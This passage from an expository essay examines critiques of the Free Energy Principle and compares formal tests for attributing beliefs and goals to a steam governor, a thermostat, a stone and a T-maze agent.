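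Baltieri, Buckley and Bruineberg (2020), in *Predictions in the eye of the beholder*, nevertheless derived the governor's effect on the engine from active inference. They gave the governor a generative model with two equations:

sensed arm angle = x + sensor noise

change in x = −α (x − ψ₀) + other noise

Here x is a hidden state of the engine, ψ₀ is the angle at which the arms come to rest, and α sets how quickly the model expects x to return to ψ₀. If α is very large, the governor's estimate of x settles at ψ₀ whatever the arms are doing. The governor then "expects" the arms to be at ψ₀ and acts to remove the difference, as the mountain car did with its expected motion:

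change in action = −learning rate × effect of action on angle × sensor precision × (sensed angle − ψ₀)

In ordinary mechanics, a steam engine close to its resting state follows

change in engine speed = −sin(ψ₀) × (c/I) × (arm angle − ψ₀)

where I is the flywheel's moment of inertia and c relates the height of the balls to the engine's torque. Baltieri and colleagues made the two equations match by setting the learning rate to 1, the effect of action to sin(ψ₀) and the sensor precision to c/I.

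These choices give the "beliefs" some odd properties. A heavier flywheel makes the governor's sensor less precise, although the flywheel doesn't affect how accurately the arms show the spindle's speed. A modeller could also halve the precision and double the learning rate without changing how the engine runs. With a small α, the same generative model describes an observer that takes no action.

The governor's goal is no better defined. The angle it "prefers" is the one at which the forces balance, and that angle changes with the load. In the mechanical equations, the cosine of the resting angle ψ₀ equals the load on the engine divided by c. If the load rises from 0.5c to 0.71c, the resting angle falls from 60 to 45 degrees and the engine settles at a speed 16% lower, although a mill owner wants the same speed under both loads.

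Baltieri and colleagues conclude that looking for this generative model inside the governor is a "category mistake". The noise terms and the large α express the uncertainty and assumptions of someone studying the machine, so the beliefs belong to the observer. They add that we could equally well treat the engine as the agent and the governor as its environment. Similarly, a physicist can use Coulomb's law to calculate the force between two electrons, but nobody concludes that the electrons calculate it.

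The forum post *Why I'm not into the Free Energy Principle* objects to the same kind of description on practical grounds. A thermostat has a metal coil that moves with the temperature and switches on a heater. It is easier to understand as a feedback system than as something that predicts a constant temperature and makes its prediction come true, although we can describe it either way.

The governor shows that a successful description in terms of free energy isn't enough evidence that a system has beliefs, though some systems may still have them. *A continuity of Markov blanket interpretations under the Free Energy Principle* (2022) distinguishes between a system that *is* a model of its surroundings, from an observer's point of view, and one that *has* a model and uses it to make inferences. The governor is a model, while a brain may have one. The paper suggests saying that a system has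 a model when doing so leads researchers to testable predictions they would not otherwise have made. The description of the governor leads to no such predictions, since Baltieri and colleagues chose its numbers to reproduce an equation that engineers already had.

Constant, Clark and Friston (2021), in *Representation Wars*, use another criterion, counting a process as representational if it is about something and can be right or wrong about it. In their view, planning meets this criterion because scoring a plan requires predictions about future hidden states. Such predictions can be false, whereas the governor's estimate of x always equals ψ₀ and no observation can correct it.

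### Counterexamples to the mathematics

Biehl and colleagues examined the version of the argument that Friston published in 2013 and found that several of its steps do not follow. One problem is that researchers had used "Markov blanket" for two different properties. The first is that the inside and outside of a system influence each other only through the blanket. The second is that they are statistically independent once we know the blanket's present state. Biehl and colleagues prove that a system can have either property without the other.

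Their counterexample uses one number each for the outside, the sensory state, the active state and the inside. The outside and the inside never act on each other directly. Yet among moments when the sensory and active states have the same values, the outside and the inside have a correlation of 0.15. This can happen because both depend on the blanket's earlier states, which can't be fully worked out from its present state.

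Another problem is in the step from free energy to inference. The KL divergence between the encoded belief and the correct one has a slope of zero, and the 2013 argument was that the two beliefs must therefore be equal. But a constant divergence also has a slope of zero. If the hut's belief about the weather were always 10 degrees too high, with a correct standard deviation of 5 degrees, the divergence would be 2 nats in every state. Biehl and colleagues show that the divergence can be arbitrarily large even in systems with both kinds of blanket.

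Later versions of the theory also assume that no circulating flow links the blanket with the inside or the outside. Combined with the wiring condition, this means that the sensory states can't directly influence the inside and the active states can't directly influence the outside, which makes the names "sensory" and "active" hard to justify.

*Some interesting observations on the free energy principle*, a 2020 reply, argues that the principle covers only blankets that arise from sparse wiring, and that the counterexamples don't violate the assumptions behind the principle's central result. It also concedes that early papers had not made the sparse-wiring restriction explicit. Biehl and colleagues accept that newer versions avoid some of their objections by attributing beliefs to the most likely inside state, given the blanket, instead of the actual one. But the most likely inside state is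 calculated entirely from the blanket, so it is unclear why the belief should belong to the inside. None of this affects the T-maze agent, whose designers built it to minimize free energy.

Aguilera, Millidge and colleagues (2021), in *How particular is the physics of the free energy principle?*, tested the argument on the simplest systems that could satisfy it, those with linear equations and weak connections. They found that the required blankets occur without circulating flows only in a very narrow range of cases. These cases require perception and action to mirror each other in a way that would be highly unusual for a living thing.

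Their more serious objection is that the argument confuses the average rate of change with the rate at which an average changes. Suppose the hut's wall is at its average temperature. If the wall has been warming, the inside lags 2 degrees behind and is warming by a degree an hour. If the wall has been cooling, the inside is 2 degrees above it and cooling by a degree an hour. Over all such moments, the average rate of change is zero, which suggests a steady temperature. But anyone who knew the hut's recent history would expect either warming or cooling.

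Some proponents claim only that systems minimize free energy on average. That claim is safer, but it doesn't predict how an individual system will behave, which is what we normally want from an account of an agent's goals. Aguilera and colleagues compare it to saying that a population maximizes its fitness on average, which tells us little about what any one animal will do.

Proponents have accepted part of this criticism. Ramstead and Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Some Minimal Notes on Notation and Minima*, agree that earlier papers were ambiguous about how the most likely state changes, but say that Aguilera and colleagues misinterpret the relation between surprise and free energy. Sakthivadivel (2022), in *Regarding Flows Under the Free Energy Principle*, calls Aguilera and colleagues' derivations largely correct but not fatal to the principle. He proposes giving up the state-based version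 for certain simple systems and conjectures that a path-based version would apply much more widely.

### A blanket in a model and a boundary in the world

Even a flawless derivation would leave open what a Markov blanket is. In *The Emperor's New Markov Blankets* (2022), Jelle Bruineberg, Krzysztof Dołęga, Joe Dewhurst and Manuel Baltieri point out that the concept comes from Judea Pearl's work on probabilistic graphs, where a blanket identifies which variables a statistician can ignore. They call this a Pearl blanket. A Friston blanket is supposed to be a real boundary between an agent and its environment, such as a cell membrane. They argue that finding a Pearl blanket in a model does not establish that a Friston blanket exists in the world, and that the mathematics doesn't supply the assumptions needed to link the two.

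In the courier's model, once she has decided to take the bridge, only a traffic jam can make her late. If we know whether there is a jam, the radio report doesn't help us predict any better whether she will arrive on time. The jam is therefore a Pearl blanket between the report and her arrival, but it isn't a boundary of either.

Blankets also depend on which variables a modeller includes. In a model with three temperatures, the wall separates the inside of the hut from the weather. If the modeller adds an open window to the model, the wall no longer separates them, although the hut is the same. A membrane is a better candidate for a real boundary because biologists can identify it without a statistical model. But then they are using biology to find the boundary, and statistics at most to confirm that it separates the two sides.

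### From inert particles to strange ones

Friston and colleagues developed the path-based version, which assigns probabilities to whole trajectories instead of momentary states and doesn't assume a steady state. For the bead, the most likely path from two micrometres out is a smooth return that covers about 63% of the distance in two seconds. The bead deviates from this path only when noise pushes it. To stay at two micrometres for a full second, it would need a steady push that adds 0.5 nats to the surprise of its path.

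This removes the assumption that caused many of the technical problems, but Friston and colleagues still say we can interpret the most likely paths as preferred ones.

Friston and colleagues, however, distinguish several kinds of "particle", their word for anything with an inside and a blanket. Inert particles have no active states, so an outside observer can never tell whether they make inferences. Friston and colleagues say that this keeps the theory from attributing minds to everything. Active particles have active states, and are conservative if random noise hardly affects them, which they suggest may be true of all large objects. Conservative particles look as if they seek information and preferred sensations. A conservative particle is "strange" if its active states influence its inside only indirectly, through what it senses. It then has to infer its own actions as well as the outside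 world, and Friston and colleagues suggest that strange particles may be suitable for describing sentient behaviour.

This classification probably doesn't separate agents from other things. Even a stone that seems inert can count as an active particle if we call its surface sensory and the layer beneath it active. After a sunny day, the stone's warm core heats that layer, which heats the surface and then the air. Because the stone is large, it is probably conservative too, and would then look as if it had preferences.

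A thermostat raises the opposite problem. Its heater affects its switch only by warming the room, which then warms the coil. On its wiring alone, a thermostat therefore seems to be a strange particle, like an agent that plans, even though Friston and colleagues compare ordinary conservative particles to a thermostat. The definition captures a feature that is common to planning agents but also found in much simpler devices.

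### The principle as a method

Ramstead, Sakthivadivel and colleagues (2022), in *On Bayesian Mechanics*, avoid most of these difficulties by claiming less. They present the principle as a method for building models rather than a statement about what things "really are". Modellers start from a stipulated definition of a thing and can then use the principle to write equations for whatever fits that definition. By "belief" they always mean a probability distribution. They compare the principle to the principle of stationary action, which physicists use to calculate a ball's path as the one that makes a certain quantity stationary, without inferring that the ball compares paths.

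On this reading, the bead has no goals in the ordinary sense, and the principle gives no reason to think otherwise. The reading is also consistent with Baltieri and colleagues' view of who holds the governor's beliefs. But it limits what the principle can explain. Ramstead and colleagues still say the principle is supposed to explain why self-organizing systems seem to resist decay. A definition that applies only to things that keep their structure can help us describe how they keep it, but it can't explain why those things exist and others have fallen apart.

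In the abstract for the University of Twente's *Philosophy Colloquium Lecture* (2026), Ramstead acknowledges that enthusiasts have presented the principle as an empirical law, a mathematical theory of every thing, a metaphysics of mind and a theory of consciousness, and that it can hardly be all of these. He says it has in some respects "yet to live up to the hype" and asks whether it is "too true to be good".

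### Stricter tests for beliefs and goals

If a description fits nearly everything that persists, we need a stricter test to find out which systems have beliefs and goals. Nathaniel Virgo, Simon McGregor and Martin Biehl, one of the critics above, developed one in *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners* (2021). A machine passes if we can assign a belief to each of its internal states so that, whenever an input moves it from one state to another, Bayes' rule turns the belief assigned to the old state into the one assigned to the new state. This must hold for every possible input at every step, not just on average.

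If a machine counts heads and tails, we can interpret its counts as a belief about the coin's bias, starting from the assumption that every bias is equally likely. After two heads and one tail, the predicted probability of heads on the next toss is 3/5. Another head raises the head count to three and the probability to 4/6, as Bayes' rule requires. The same interpretation would fail for a faulty machine that added two to its count for every head.

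Even a stone passes this test, but only trivially. We can describe it as having one belief and treating every input as uninformative, so it never updates that belief.

A thermostat's switch has two states, on and off. We can interpret them as certainty that the room is cold and certainty that it is warm, if we assume the sensor is never wrong. Suppose the sensor is right 90% of the time and the temperature isn't changing. Starting from even odds, one "cold" reading should make the thermostat 90% sure that the room is cold, and a second should make it 99% sure. But the switch is in the same state after both readings, so it can't represent the difference. The T-maze agent can weigh evidence this way because it stores a probability for each side of the maze.

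The test covers only beliefs. Biehl and Virgo (2022) extended it to goals in *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* by also requiring the machine to choose the best actions for some reward, given the beliefs we assign to it.

In *Formalising the Intentional Stance 1* (2024), McGregor, Virgo and timorl formalize the philosopher Daniel Dennett's proposal to treat a system as a rational agent with beliefs and desires if that helps to predict what it does. They describe a goal as a condition for success, much like the optimality variable in control as inference, and ask which systems behave as if they were trying to meet such a condition. They prove that every system has at least a trivial interpretation of this kind, and that a system has an interpretation under which its behaviour is the only optimal one if and only if the system is deterministic.

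Even a stone meets this uniqueness condition if success means never moving, because lying still is then the only optimal behaviour. A reliable thermostat also meets it. The T-maze agent doesn't, because it chooses its moves at random in proportion to their scores, and whenever a random mixture of actions is optimal, each action in the mixture would be just as good by itself. Knowing that a system has a unique rational interpretation therefore doesn't help much in deciding whether it is an agent.

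Matt MacDermott, James Fox, Francesco Belardinelli and Tom Everitt measure goals by degree in *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (2024). They start with a utility function and work out the soft-optimal policies for it at different temperatures. The score shows how much better the best of these policies predicts the system's actions than a uniform guess does:

score = average of [ ln π(a | s) − ln(1/n) ]

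Here π(a | s) is the probability that the soft-optimal policy assigns to the action the system took, and n is the number of available actions. A system that acts at random scores zero, as does any system whose actions can't affect the utility in question.

A reliable thermostat has two actions, heating and not heating. If the utility function rewards a comfortable room, a soft-optimal policy with a very low temperature predicts every action, so the thermostat scores ln 2, or 0.69 nats per decision. If a loose contact makes it do the wrong thing 10% of the time, its score falls to 0.37. For its first move, the T-maze agent chooses the cue 91% of the time and each arm 4.5% of the time. With a utility function that rewards food and penalizes shocks, it scores 0.73 nats out of a possible 1.10. The score reflects how reliably a system pursues a goal, not how much thought goes into it, so the T-maze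 agent can plan and still score only slightly higher than the reliable thermostat, and further below its own maximum.

A stone scores zero if it has only one available action, since ln 1 is zero. But a modeller could say that the stone had five options, staying put or moving in one of four directions, and always chose to stay. With a utility function that rewards staying put, the stone would score ln 5, or 1.61, far more than the thermostat. So the stone scores zero only if we have already decided that it doesn't make choices. MacDermott and colleagues also allow a search over many utility functions. If that search had no limits, every deterministic machine would get the maximum score, because some utility function would reward exactly what it does.

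| Approach | Stone | Thermostat | T-maze agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friston and colleagues' kinds of particle | Inert, or active if its core warms its surface | Conservative, and perhaps strange | Strange |
| Consistent Bayesian interpretation | One belief that never changes | Certainty about the present reading | Beliefs that weigh evidence |
| Intentional stance | Uniquely optimal for lying still | Uniquely optimal for a steady temperature | Optimal only if we allow for randomness or ties |
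| Maximum-entropy goal-directedness | 0, or 1.61 if we give it five options | 0.69 out of 0.69 | 0.73 out of 1.10 on its first move |

Only the test for consistent beliefs ranks the three in the order most people would expect. It ranks them by how many different beliefs their internal states can support. The two approaches that rely on behaviour alone can rank a motionless stone above an agent that looks for food.

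Looking inside also helps to separate goals from beliefs. A room warms from 20 to 22°C if someone turns the thermostat's dial up to 22, or if the dial stays at 20 but the coil starts to read two degrees too low. Someone who sees only the room's temperature can't tell a new target from a false reading, but an engineer can, by opening the case and comparing the coil with another thermometer. If someone moves the laser beam two micrometres to the right, the bead settles that much further to the right. We could say that it has a new goal or that it is mistaken about where the old one is, but no part of the bead would be different in the two cases.
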